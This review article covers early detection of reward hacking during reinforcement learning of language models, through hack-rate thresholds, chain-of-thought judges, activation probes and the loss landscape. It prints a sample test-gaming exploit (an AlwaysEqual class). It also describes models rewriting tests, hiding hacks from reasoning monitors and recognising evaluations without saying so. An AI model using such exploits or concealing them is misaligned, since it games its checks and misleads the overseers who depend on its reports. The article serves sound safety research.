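# Detecting reward exploits from a model's internals before its hack rate rises

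## What is a reward exploit, and where might a model show it before using it often?

In reinforcement learning, an AI system acts, a program or a person gives the result a number (the reward), and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models rely on this method for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers easily. But the reward rarely measures exactly what the developers want. A reward exploit, or hack, is an output that earns a high reward through a flaw in the reward without doing the intended task. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes an early case from a racing game, in which a boat sped in circles collecting bonus items and never completed the course.

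Developers usually notice an exploit only once it is common, and by then training has been strengthening it for some time. Several research groups have therefore looked for earlier signs in the model's written reasoning, the numbers the network computes as it runs, and the geometry of its weights.

### One task, two scores

Suppose the task is to write a Python function that sorts a list of numbers. A test harness, which is a program that runs the submitted code on prepared inputs, calls the function on [3, 1, 2] and checks that the result equals [1, 2, 3]. A handful of such checks produces the reward. Now, Python lets a programmer decide what "equals" means for any new kind of object, so a model can submit this:

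```python
class AlwaysEqual:
    def __eq__(self, other):
        return True

def sort_list(numbers):
    return AlwaysEqual()
```

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) deliberately left three hacks open in a coding environment at the UK AI Security Institute. In the first, a function meant to sort instead returns an object that counts as equal to everything, so every check in the harness passes. The second ends the program with a success code before any test has run, and the third rewrites the test report so that failures appear as passes.

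Detecting the exploit requires a second score. The proxy reward is the imperfect score used in training, here the handful of equality checks. The gold reward is a fuller score that measures the intended task and is never given to the training algorithm. For the sorting task, a gold suite might try many more lists and confirm that the function returned an ordinary list before comparing anything. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) used an incomplete test harness as the proxy and a complete one as gold, and counted a program as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the proxy and below 0.1 on the gold. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) used an arithmetic puzzle whose answer a machine can verify exactly, which allows a cleaner rule that counts a submission as a hack if its proxy reward is 1 and its true reward is 0.

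The two scores can diverge sharply. When Beigi and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on the flawed harness, its proxy pass rate rose to 0.86, but its gold pass rate peaked at 0.49 near training step 100 and then fell to 0.12. Anyone watching only the proxy would have thought the run was going well. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, treat this as a case of Goodhart's law, which says that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. They point out that this also happens with automatic checks such as unit tests, because they cover so little of what the developer cares about.

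A gap between the scores does not prove an exploit, though. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems, each with a weak verifier and a secure one. In one training run, many of the apparent hacks were genuine but buggy attempts that passed because the tests covered too little. This complicates the search for internal signs of exploits, because a buggy sorting function and an AlwaysEqual object can receive identical scores even when the model's internal activity is very different in the two cases.

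### How training strengthens an exploit

The usual training algorithm in these experiments is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced. For each task the model writes a group of rollouts, a rollout being one complete response or episode. The harness scores every rollout, and the algorithm compares each reward $r_i$ with the rest of its group to get an "advantage":

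$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

It then completes one training step by adjusting the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the network computes, to make rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. The formula does not depend on why a rollout scored well.

An exploit gets the largest advantage when honest success is rare. Suppose that in a group of 16 rollouts, 15 fail and one returns the AlwaysEqual object, with a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing. The exploit's advantage is about 3.9, and each failure's is about −0.26. If eight of the other rollouts had sorted the list honestly, the exploit's advantage would have been only 0.9, the same as each honest solution's. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) notes that if all 16 score the same, every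 advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to learning, however many of the answers were wrong.

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) shows roughly this pattern in a toy setting. The company trained a small language model to write short texts under stated constraints, with a hidden reward bonus for using an arbitrary word such as "silver". The word reached half of all outputs in 38 steps when the constraints were nearly impossible to satisfy together, compared with 77 steps when they were demanding but the model could still improve on them. Very easy constraints also sped up the hack (47 steps), since a model that already earns the full visible reward can learn only from the bonus.

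GRPO can reinforce an exploit only after the model has produced it. The rarest of Prime Intellect's bonus words, "Tuesday" in stories about an ancient forest, appeared in 0.16% of outputs before training. At that rate, a group of 16 rollouts contains at least one example about 2.5% of the time, and a group of 64 about 10% of the time. "Tuesday" still spread, reaching 47.7% of outputs by step 100 and still rising, while a word that started at 1.56% reached half of outputs in only 18 steps.

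In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) observed in a collection of 325 coding runs that a larger group size (more rollouts per task) could bring on frequent hacking sooner. The starting hack rate did not determine the timing, since some models that hacked more before training took longer to reach the point of hacking most of the time. Repeated runs of the same recipe also differed.

Other models never learn to hack. Only two of the eight models that Khalifa and colleagues trained directly on their puzzle did. The researchers then fine-tuned the resistant models on about 15,600 worked examples, of which 1.2% happened to contain cheating, and trained them on the puzzle again. Several picked up the exploit within 100 steps, and one ended at a hack rate above 96%, but Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero. EleutherAI similarly found that the Qwen 3 models learned to hack very slowly or not at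 all unless the prompt asked them to look for hacks. Runs in which a model doesn't learn to hack make hacking harder to study, but they are essential for testing an alarm, because an alarm that also goes off in them is of little use.

### Four places to look

The most obvious place to look for a reward exploit is the model's behaviour. During training, developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights at particular steps. The hack rate is the share of a checkpoint's rollouts that are exploits, and behavioural onset is the first step at which that rate meets a stated criterion. Counting exploits is simple but imprecise when the hack rate is low. If 1% of rollouts are exploits, a sample of 100 will contain none more than a third of the time.

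Many models write a chain of thought, which is reasoning in ordinary language, before they give an answer, and a person or another model can read it for signs of a planned exploit. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that this is useful because on hard enough tasks the model needs the written steps to reach the answer. It also warns that changes in training or model design could make this kind of monitoring impossible. Another method is to question the model directly. A researcher shows a checkpoint a fixed solution and asks whether it is correct, and whether a limited set of tests would accept it. Beigi and colleagues call this a "direct probe". The name can be slightly misleading, since the method scores written answers and does not look inside the network.

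A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Looking inside the model means examining its activations, the long vectors of numbers it computes at each layer for every token (a word or piece of a word). Activations change with the input text, even though a checkpoint's weights stay fixed. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from activations, such as whether a program cheats its tests, and it can do so before the model starts writing its answer.

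A fixed probe can track a property across a training run only if the property's direction in activation space stays roughly the same. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) extracted the directions for three concepts from a model before reinforcement learning, and then from versions trained with and without access to a hack. The directions before and after training had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, where 1 means identical. This result makes it reasonable to use one probe on every checkpoint, but it doesn't show whether the probe's reading rises before the hack rate does.

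The last and most abstract place to look is the landscape formed by plotting how badly the model performs at every possible setting of its weights. Around a good solution, this landscape may be broad and flat or narrow and steep, and the local learning coefficient (LLC) uses that difference to measure how complex the solution is. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, trained agents in a small grid world and found that regret, the shortfall from the best achievable reward, dropped in sharp steps while the LLC rose. Such a measurement could help with early warning because it needs no labelled examples of the exploit, but an agent in a grid world is very different from a language model cheating a test harness.

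### The hypothesis and its rival

The hypothesis behind this research is that a model represents an exploit before it uses it often, meaning that an observer could tell from the model's activations that a given solution will pass the tests without solving the task. Beigi and colleagues argue for a stronger version, in which training on a flawed test harness first teaches the model to judge correctness, predict what the tests will accept, and identify where the two differ, and this ability then leads to frequent hacking.

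The behaviour of capable models makes it somewhat plausible that a model could show signs of an exploit before using it often. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes game-playing models that acknowledged the rules and dismissed legitimate moves in their reasoning before they cheated. After cheating once, they almost always cheated again. But these models had finished training, so their seemingly deliberate cheating doesn't show whether such signs came before frequent cheating while they were learning.

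On the rival account, the model finds the exploit by chance. Random sampling produces an AlwaysEqual object, the object passes, and GRPO makes it more likely. The same updates strengthen the model's internal representation of the exploit, so the representation and the behaviour grow together, and a probe adds nothing to a careful count of hacks. Prime Intellect's experiments fit this account, since a one-billion-parameter model hardly needs any notion of a flawed reward to start putting "Tuesday" into forest stories.

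Some of the evidence for the strong version also supports its rival. In an example that Beigi and colleagues give from one training run, the model submits the AlwaysEqual object at step 40 with reasoning that presents it as a correct solution. Its reasoning does not mention until step 140 that the object sorts nothing and will pass the tests anyway. The example is compatible with the hypothesis, which concerns frequent use, but it rules out the simplest account, in which the model understands the trick before trying it.

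A model may encode knowledge of an exploit long before it has any tendency to use it, so a useful signal has to track something closer to use. Golechha and colleagues fine-tuned four models on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing their three hacks. The models learned the information but mostly became no more likely to hack. In later reinforcement learning, with no hints in the prompt, the two Olmo models learned to exploit the harness and the two GPT-OSS models did not. A probe that detected only knowledge of the hacks would presumably have flagged all four models before reinforcement learning began, and been wrong about the two GPT-OSS models.

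If a model's internals reveal an exploit some tens of training steps before the hack rate rises, a developer can pause the run, repair the harness and resume from a checkpoint in which the exploit is still rare. Trying to close every loophole beforehand is a poor substitute. After a series of security incidents in 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance, and that it was still fixing and removing training environments that encourage misbehaviour.

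After a late repair, a model can also return to hacking quickly, even if its hack rate has fallen to a low level. Beigi and colleagues took a checkpoint that hacked in 40% of rollouts and switched its training to the gold reward. The hack rate fell to 6% within 20 steps and later reached 3%. After 80 steps, they restored the flawed harness, and the hack rate returned to 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 in the original run. Sampling alone explains part of that speed. At a 3% hack rate, nearly two in five groups of 16 rollouts contain an exploit, so GRPO can start reinforcing it almost immediately.

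## When has an exploit emerged, judged by behaviour alone?

Lead time is the time between a signal's alarm and behavioural onset, so changing the definition of onset changes the lead time even if the signal stays the same. Researchers define onset in several ways, some of which differ greatly.

### Choosing a threshold

Beigi and colleagues define onset by the hack rate alone, as the first checkpoint where at least 25% of rollouts are exploits at two consecutive evaluations. This happened near step 164. Requiring two evaluations guards against sampling noise. If the true rate is 20% and each evaluation samples 100 rollouts, a single evaluation reaches 25% about 13% of the time, but two independent evaluations in a row do so less than 2% of the time.

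The figure of 164 comes from curves averaged over runs, which can mislead. Suppose each run jumped straight from zero to the final hack rate of about 65%, but at a different step. The average would cross 25% once about two in five runs had jumped, even though no run ever had a hack rate of 25%.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, use a relative criterion, counting a model as hacking at a given step if its exploits outnumber its correct answers. The threshold therefore rises with the model's skill at the task. Their coding model, Qwen3-4B, solved roughly 12% of problems before training and about 35% around the time hacking emerged, so a 20% hack rate would count as hacking at the earlier solve rate but not at the later one. They also count a run as hacking if its rate of correct answers falls below half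 its starting value, even without the known exploit.

A developer could also set a threshold for each class of exploit, say 10%. Three classes at 9% each would then meet the 25% criterion without any class reaching its own threshold, while a single class at 11% would reach its threshold without meeting the 25% criterion. Separate counts are most useful when a model is already hacking. Beigi and colleagues also continued training from their checkpoint with a 40% hack rate, with two of the three kinds of exploit blocked. Within 60 steps, the remaining kind made up 49% to 61% of rollouts, depending on which one they had left open. The total was already above 25% at the checkpoint, so the 25% criterion could not have detected the rise of that one exploit.

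Although final hack rates vary widely, defining onset as a fraction of each run's own maximum, such as half, does not work as a warning criterion. The maximum is unknown until the run ends, and longer training can change it. This definition also gives an onset to every run with even one exploit. A run that never exceeds two exploits in 500 rollouts would still cross half its maximum, so it would count as positive when it should have been a negative run for testing false alarms.

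All of these criteria depend on a second score. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that nothing in the training record can replace that score when an automatic checker accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. The checker gives the same score to every answer it accepts, so the training record looks the same whether or not those answers include hacks, even if the record includes the model's weights and gradients. The proof assumes that the monitor knows nothing else about correctness, but a person who reads an AlwaysEqual object can see that it sorts nothing.

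### Attempts and successes

Not every attempted exploit earns a high reward, and counting the failures can move the onset all the way to the start of training.

*From Rebound to Remedy*, for example, trained two small models on medium and hard programming problems and let them edit the test function. A program earned 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing every test. Many rollouts rewrote the tests from the first step, but most failed because the new tests still contained real checks that the model's own solution could not pass. Between about steps 10 and 25, the models mostly tried to solve the problems honestly. They then went back to rewriting the tests, this time with print statements that checked nothing, and successful hacks soon dominated. The pattern appeared in all five random seeds for both models.

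The exploit emerges at step 0 if we count attempts, but at about step 25 if we count only successes. A monitor that flags any tampering could therefore appear to give about 25 steps of warning, even though anyone reading the rollouts would have seen the same tampering just as soon.

The researchers suggest that the honest phase helped the models learn what kind of output would pass. But selection alone may explain the change. A rewrite that fails its own checks gets a low reward and becomes less likely, so if a few early rewrites already used print statements, training would have favoured those.

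Early attempts to hack also don't guarantee that a model will later hack successfully. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and never returned to hacking, while the weaker Llama model did return to it. Limiting how many correct rollouts could contribute to each update shortened the honest phase and made the successful hacks start earlier.

The onset also depends on whether partly correct programs count as hacks. Beigi and colleagues don't count a program as a hack if it passes the flawed tests but only some of the full tests. These programs became more common before outright hacking took over, so counting them would have put the onset earlier.

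### An environment with a planted flaw

It would help to have training runs in which the flaw and its effect on the reward are known exactly. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built an environment called CHERRL for this purpose. A language model acting as a judge scores each response against a written rubric, and a second judge looks for one planted feature, such as particular words or self-praise. The training reward is

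$$\text{proxy} = \text{clean score} + 0.5\,b$$

where $b$ is 1 if the second judge finds the feature and 0 otherwise. Since the researchers record the two parts separately, they can see how much of the reward comes from the planted flaw.

One way to date onset is to take the first step where two smoothed measures both pass a threshold. The first measure is the average bonus, with thresholds of 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12 (in effect, 16%, 20% or 24% of outputs earning it). The second is how common the feature is among the highest-scoring outputs, with thresholds from 15% to 30%. Of the results from the 12 threshold combinations, the most frequent is the reference onset, and the earliest and latest give a range.

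| Task and planted feature | Reference onset (step) | Range across thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Health questions, polite or reassuring closings | 68 | 68–79 |
| Health questions, particular words | 91 | 91–95 |
| Instruction following, particular words | 116 | 115–161 |
| Instruction following, three-part format | 301 | 301–443 |
| Health questions, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 |
| Instruction following, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 |

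In two other combinations of task and feature, the model never learned to hack. In the six where it did, changing only the threshold moved the onset by 4 to 142 steps. A lead of 40 steps would be well above that shift in four of these runs but below it in the other two.

The large differences between features partly reflect how often each feature already appeared in good answers. In the first 60 steps, reassuring closings were about as common in good answers to health questions as in bad ones, and the model exploited them early. Self-praise was more common in bad answers, so ordinary training worked against it at first. This relationship holds within each task, but it is based on only six runs.

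Even in CHERRL, the onset of hacking is a convention, and Wang and colleagues say it should not be treated as absolute ground truth. Five of them rated 120 responses without knowing the training step, and pairs of raters agreed on 85% of labels on average. This shows that people can recognise the planted features fairly consistently, but it cannot determine how common a feature must be before hacking has begun.

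### What a sample can miss

A low threshold gives an earlier onset, but it also needs many more rollouts. Suppose a developer samples 500 rollouts and finds no exploits. The highest hack rate that would still produce this result 5% of the time is the solution of

$$(1-h)^{500} = 0.05$$

which is about 0.6%. So 500 clean rollouts cannot rule out a hack rate of 1 in 200. With the 256 responses that Wong and colleagues generate at each training step, the bound is about 1.2%. Pushing it down to 1 in 10,000 would take roughly 30,000 clean rollouts, unless the developer used a method such as importance sampling to look for rare exploits more efficiently.

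These figures assume that the rollouts are independent, but the 256 responces come from only 16 problems, with 16 attempts at each. If an exploit is much easier to find on some problems than on others, the sample contains less information than 256 independent responses would.

The measured exploit rate is still noisy once exploits start to appear. If the true rate is 1%, a sample of 500 will usually contain between 1 and 10 exploits, giving an estimate between 0.2% and 2%.

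### How two thresholds can produce a lead

Suppose that 1 in 10,000 rollouts is an exploit at step 0, and that every training step multiplies the odds of hacking (exploits divided by all other rollouts) by $e^{0.08}$, or about 1.083. The hack rate $h_t$ at step $t$ then follows

$$\ln\frac{h_t}{1-h_t} = \ln\frac{h_0}{1-h_0} + 0.08\,t$$

and reaches various thresholds at these steps:

| Hack rate | Step reached |
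|---|---|
| 0.6% | 51 |
| 1% | 58 |
| 10% | 88 |
| 25% | 101 |
| 50% | 115 |

A probe's output could simply be the hack rate in different units. If its alarm is set at the reading that corresponds to a 1% hack rate, and behavioural onset is at 25%, the alarm goes off about 44 steps before onset. But the probe provides no information beyond what a count of exploits would.

This lead depends on the growth rate, so a long lead may mean only that the exploit spread slowly. Going from 1% to 25% multiplies the odds by 33, which takes $\ln 33 / 0.08$, or about 44 steps. If the odds grew half as fast, the same worthless probe would have a lead of 87 steps.

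### Do exploits really grow this way?

The example is idealised, mainly because it keeps the growth factor constant. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show which parts of it hold in general. They apply the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how a trait spreads under natural selection, to reinforcement learning. For any fixed property of a model's outputs, the change in its average level over one training step is

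$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

where $s$ measures the property in an output and $\omega$ is the factor by which the step changes that output's probability. If $s$ is 1 for exploits and 0 for everything else, then $T$ is the hack rate $h$, and the equation becomes

$$\Delta h = h(1-h)(\omega_H - \omega_N)$$

with $\omega_H$ the average factor for exploits and $\omega_N$ the average for all other outputs. This is the same as multiplying the odds of hacking by $\omega_H/\omega_N$. The worked example thus assumes that every step favours exploits over other outputs by the same 8.3%.

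Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small language model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions with a suggested answer in the prompt. The reward depended only on correctness. When the suggestion was right at least half the time in training, the model ended up following almost every wrong suggestion, and the equation closely tracked the change. But the equation can describe a change only after it happens, because calculating $\omega$ requires the model from both before and after the step. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) addresses this gap with a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

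The growth factor is likely to change. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a rule in which an output's probability changes in proportion to its current value, plus noise from the choice of problems and rollouts. The proportional part makes a rare exploit grow exponentially only while the multiplier stays the same, and the multiplier depends on the rewards and probabilities of the model's other outputs.

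Moya and colleagues go further, using the log odds $z$ of hacks against correct answers. (The criterion that exploits outnumber correct answers is the same as $z > 0$.) They find

$$\dot z = p(1-p)\left[L + q\,\lVert \bar s_H - \bar s_G \rVert^2\right]$$

Here $\dot z$ is the rate at which $z$ changes, $p$ is the share of outputs that the checker accepts, and $q$ is the share of accepted outputs that are hacks. The vectors $\bar s_H$ and $\bar s_G$ are the directions in which changing the weights most increases the log probability of hacks and of correct answers. The term containing $q$ is never negative and grows as hacks become more common, so hacks can make further hacks more likely. $L$, which the paper calls leakage, is positive when an update that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct answers. It can also be negative.

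While hacks are rare, $q$ is close to zero, and whether hacks become more common relative to correct answers depends almost entirely on $L$. If $L$ is negative, they become rarer relative to correct answers at first, although both may still become more common as failures decline. A constant growth rate is therefore hardest to justify at very low hack rates, where an early warning would be most valuable. Moya and colleagues' derivation describes smooth gradient ascent, without GRPO's sampling noise or its division by the standard deviation, so it shows which factors affect the hack rate but does not predict the curve of a real run.

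Published results give rough estimates of the growth rate, measured here as the change in log odds per step. In Beigi and colleagues' run, the hack rate rose from 25% near step 164 to about 40% near step 180, a growth rate of 0.04. Growth was faster, at 0.11, when they restored the flawed harness after training on the gold reward. In Prime Intellect's experiment, use of the word "Tuesday" grew at an average of about 0.06. A rate of 0.08 is thus realistic for some runs. In CHERRL's three-part-format run, however, the feature took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, a rate of only 0.004. The model had difficulty producing this format. When asked for it directly, the model succeeded in only 66% of trials, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

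### Variation between runs

The smooth curve also leaves out chance variation in when training first samples an exploit. At a hack rate of 1 in 10,000 and 256 rollouts per step, only about 2.5% of steps contain an exploit. If the rate stayed constant, the first exploit would appear after about 40 steps on average. It would appear within about four steps in one run in ten, and after more than 90 steps in another one in ten. Two runs with identical settings could easily differ in onset by more than the 44-step "lead" in the example.

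There is much less evidence about this variation than about thresholds. Wong and colleagues repeated each experiment with ten seeds and note that hacking can emerge earlier or later, but their main measure is the share of runs that end up hacking. The test-rewriting models in *From Rebound to Remedy* behaved consistently across five seeds, perhaps because so many rollouts tampered with the tests from the start that training did not depend on discovering the exploit by chance. CHERRL's six reference onsets come from one run each, so their ranges reflect only the choice of threshold, and the full uncertainty is presumably wider.

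## Does the chain of thought reveal an exploit before the hack rate rises?

A count of exploits covers only what a model submits. The model's reasoning before it submits might reveal an exploit earlier, because a single passage about fooling the tests could alert a developer while successful hacks are still too rare to count reliably. This works only if the model writes down what it is doing.

### From reasoning text to a curve

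Chain-of-thought monitoring uses a second language model as a judge. Researchers collect rollouts from each checkpoint, ideally on the same tasks, and ask the judge about each transcript, for instance whether the model planned to pass the tests without solving the problem. The judge outputs yes or no, or a score that the researchers compare with a threshold. They then plot the share of flagged rollouts at each checkpoint, and the alarm goes off at the first step where the curve meets a stated criterion.

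Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI applied this method to reward hacking in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). They found judges that read the model's reasoning caught more hacks than judges that saw only its actions, according to the summary in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (Duzan and Cooper Stickland, 2026).

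Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025) found the same across a broad set of evaluations in *Monitoring Monitorability*. Judges that read only the reasoning far outperformed judges that read only tool calls, tool results and final answers, and judges that read everything generally did best. One evaluation uses programming tasks that can't be solved honestly, so any passing result must be a hack. In one rollout, the model writes in its reasoning that its trick is "arguably cheating", but in another it hacks the tests without any such remark and tells the user that it has fixed the problem.

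Guan and colleagues score a judge by multiplying the share of real cases it flags by the share of other cases it leaves alone. Random guessing scores 0.25. Unlike many common measures, this score doesn't change just because hacks become more frequent, which helps when comparing checkpoints. When hacks are rare, though, many of a judge's flags can still be false alarms. If both rates are 99%, half of the flagged rollouts are real hacks at a hack rate of 1%, and about 9% are at a hack rate of 0.1%.

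*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) sets each judge's threshold so that it wrongly flags 2% of honest passes. With the reasoning hidden, the judge Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 86% of the hacks by the open model gpt-oss-20b on one set of impossible coding tasks, but only 61% of those by models with extra character training. Hiding the reasoning raised Haiku's catch rate on one benchmark and lowered it on another, so seeing the reasoning does not always help a judge that can already see the actions.

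Suppose a judge catches 86% of hacks and wrongly flags 2% of other rollouts. In 256 rollouts, it would flag about five at a hack rate of zero and about seven at a hack rate of 1%, a difference well within sampling noise. A judge that only labels completed hacks is still useful to a developer who has no gold reward, but it can't be expected to beat a careful count made with one. To give earlier warning, the judge has to flag something that comes before successful hacks, such as a plan, a failed attempt, or more frequent reasoning about how the task is graded.

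### Is reasoning text an internal signal?

A model generates its reasoning one token at a time, just as it generates its answer, so the reasoning is a kind of behaviour that anyone can read without access to the network's activations. But the model also processes this text while it writes the answer, so a plan in the reasoning can influence the answer.

The chain of thought is still only part of the computation, since information can pass from the prompt to the answer through the activations without being written down. Guan and colleagues argue that a monitor doesn't need a complete account of the computation if it can predict the property of interest from what the model writes. This standard is reasonable for early warning too, but the prediction has to work at checkpoints where the exploit is still rare.

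GRPO also trains the reasoning directly. When a rollout earns a high reward, the update makes both its reasoning and its answer more likely. If an exploit earns the same reward whether or not the reasoning explains it, the reward does not favour explaining it.

### A curve that rose without the hacks

OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) has curves of this kind, measured on checkpoints from part of the reinforcement learning that produced o3, before any safety training. On alignment evaluations, the share of rollouts whose reasoning identified the situation as an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Metagaming, the paper's term for reasoning about grading and oversight more generally, rose on both alignment and capability evaluations. Longer reasoning does not explain the rise, since in one environment metagaming kept rising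 while the length of the reasoning stayed roughly constant.

Yet successful reward hacking across the training environments remained very low over the same period. As a warning of hacking, the rising curve would have been a false alarm, at least up to that point. It may well have been a sign of something else, since the model also searched more often for a supposed grader. But a model can reason about a grader without having found a flaw in the reward.

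The judge's question can also become outdated during training. The model increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for oversight outside the scenario, which the researchers noticed only through extensive manual review. A keyword search written at step 0 would have missed much of this language.

A drop in metagaming is also hard to interpret. In a test where the model could falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% at a late checkpoint to 2.7% in the deployed model, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The OpenAI researchers could not yet tell whether the model had stopped reasoning about oversight or only stopped writing about it.

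### Does reasoning stay readable during training?

A judge's detection rate can change between checkpoints while the hack rate stays the same. If the detection rate rises from 40% to 55%, the judge flags over a third more hacks even though the model's behaviour hasn't changed.

Changes of about this size do occur. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained two small reasoning models for 800 steps on different kinds of problems. They used the same score as Guan and colleagues to measure how well a judge could tell when a hint in the prompt had influenced the answer. Most of the improvement came in the first 300 steps. Training on a mixture of all the problem types raised the score by up to 0.15 in those steps and by another 0.09 later. Training on mathematics alone raised it by 0.11, but the score then dropped and did not return to its peak. Training on science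 problems sometimes made the reasoning less informative. Better task performance did not reliably make the reasoning more readable.

Guan and colleagues saw a similar early rise in two frontier runs, for o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. The scores then mostly held steady, apart from a considerable drop partway through the Codex run, and they tended to rise and fall with the length of the reasoning. This is fairly good news for monitoring in general, but it complicates early warning, because the judge's sensitivity changes fastest in the early steps, when an alarm would be most useful.

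Both studies relied heavily on tests where researchers changed the prompt and knew what influence to look for. Duzan and Cooper Stickland show that the form of the influence strongly affects detection. They gave seven reasoning models an irrelevant detail that tended to change the answer, such as a remark about an airline's labour practices. In one version the detail was a casual aside, and in the other the user told the model to act on it and hide having done so. The judge detected 60% to 94% of the changed answers in the version with the order, because the order itself appeared in the reasoning. With the casual aside, detection was 41 to 46 percentage points lower in two of the four task types.

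An exploit learned in training is usually closer to the casual aside, since nobody instructs the model to hide it. The researchers also told the judge exactly which detail to look for, which a developer looking for an unknown exploit wouldn't know. On one task type, detection rose from 12% to 51% when the model had to connect several scattered facts to use the detail. So a complicated exploit may leave more evidence in the reasoning than a simple one, though the judge still missed about half the cases.

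### Training on the judge's verdict

Baker and colleagues tested penalising the model whenever the judge recognised a planned exploit. *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Turpin, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) reports that, with enough pressure, the model learns to hide its hacking instead of giving it up. The penalty applies only to what the judge can detect, so a hack with innocent-looking reasoning avoids it and still earns the reward. The judge would then flag fewer exploits while the hack rate rose.

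Guan and colleagues deliberately rewarded models about the size of o4-mini for reasoning that made their later actions hard to predict. The models mostly responded by writing much less, and some of their reasoning eventually shrank to a single filler word such as "Weasel". A narrower penalty on mentioning three topics, including reward hacking, had little effect except for a small decline on the impossible coding tasks. The researchers suspect the penalty rarely applied because these topics seldom came up in the training data.

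Developers have also exposed reasoning to the reward by accident. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during Claude Mythos's training, and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports similar accidents and no clear loss of monitorability. Redwood Research reviewed that analysis and agrees that it rules out a huge and easily measured effect, but argues that a subtler effect on the grader could still have done serious damage.

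Such damage may be repairable. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) took three models with degraded reasoning and trained them further in a way that strengthened the statistical link between reasoning and output. This training recovered most or all of the lost monitorability.

### Teaching a model to mention the exploit

Turpin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B before reinforcement learning to try to make its later hacks visible. They used multiple-choice questions with a cue pointing to a wrong answer, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured it. Their method, verbalization fine-tuning, trains the model on worked examples that attribute the answer to the cue. They then trained the model with GRPO, using a flawed reward function that rewarded the cued wrong answer on 90% of questions. They tested mainly on types of cue that the worked examples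 had not included.

Their main measure was the share of all responses that were undetected hacks:

$$\text{undetected} = \text{cue influence rate} \times (1 - \text{verbalization rate})$$

The cue influence rate is how often the cue determines the model's answer. The verbalization rate is the fraction of those cases in which the chain of thought mentions the cue's influence.

| Preparation before reinforcement learning | Verbalization rate after it | Undetected hacks after it |
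|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 88% |
| Training to ignore cues | 1% | 99% |
| Verbalization fine-tuning | 94% | 6% |

All three models ended up following the cues almost every time, so they differed only in what they wrote. Training the model to ignore cues initially looked better because it cut their influence from 10% to 2.5%. The flawed reward then taught that model to use the cues again, and it almost never mentioned them.

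The experiment measured detection at the end of training and did not test lead time, but its results give a rough idea of how a monitor would have behaved. Without verbalization fine-tuning, the cue already influenced about 10% of answers before reinforcement learning, and the model verbalized this influence in 8% of those cases. A judge would have flagged under 1% of responses at the start and only about 11% at the end, when nearly every response was a hack, so an alarm set to go off at 25% of responses flagged would never have done so. With the fine-tuning, the judge would have flagged roughly 4% to 5% of responses at the start, which is much easier to detect in a small sample.

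Late in training, though, the fine-tuned model mentioned cues almost every time, even in the few cases where the cues had not determined its answer. Turpin and colleagues also warn that teaching a model to write about exploits could lead it to find complex ones it would otherwise miss. The hacks in their experiments were simple enough to need no reasoning.

### Recognition that the model does not write down

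Anthropic has stronger evidence that models leave information out of their text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from that description. Descriptions earned more reward when the reconstruction was more accurate. Researchers can then read the descriptions for information missing from the model's own text.

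The activation method was applied to Claude Opus 4.6 on 16 evaluations. It described the activations at 50 random tokens from each response, and a response counted as test-aware if any of the 50 descriptions mentioned an evaluation. More than 5% of responses were test-aware by this measure on 10 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never said that it was being tested. The model said so in more than 5% of its responses only in a scenario about blackmail. In that scenario, the activation method detected less awareness than the model expressed in writing, apparently because the random tokens missed the short passage where the model discussed being tested.

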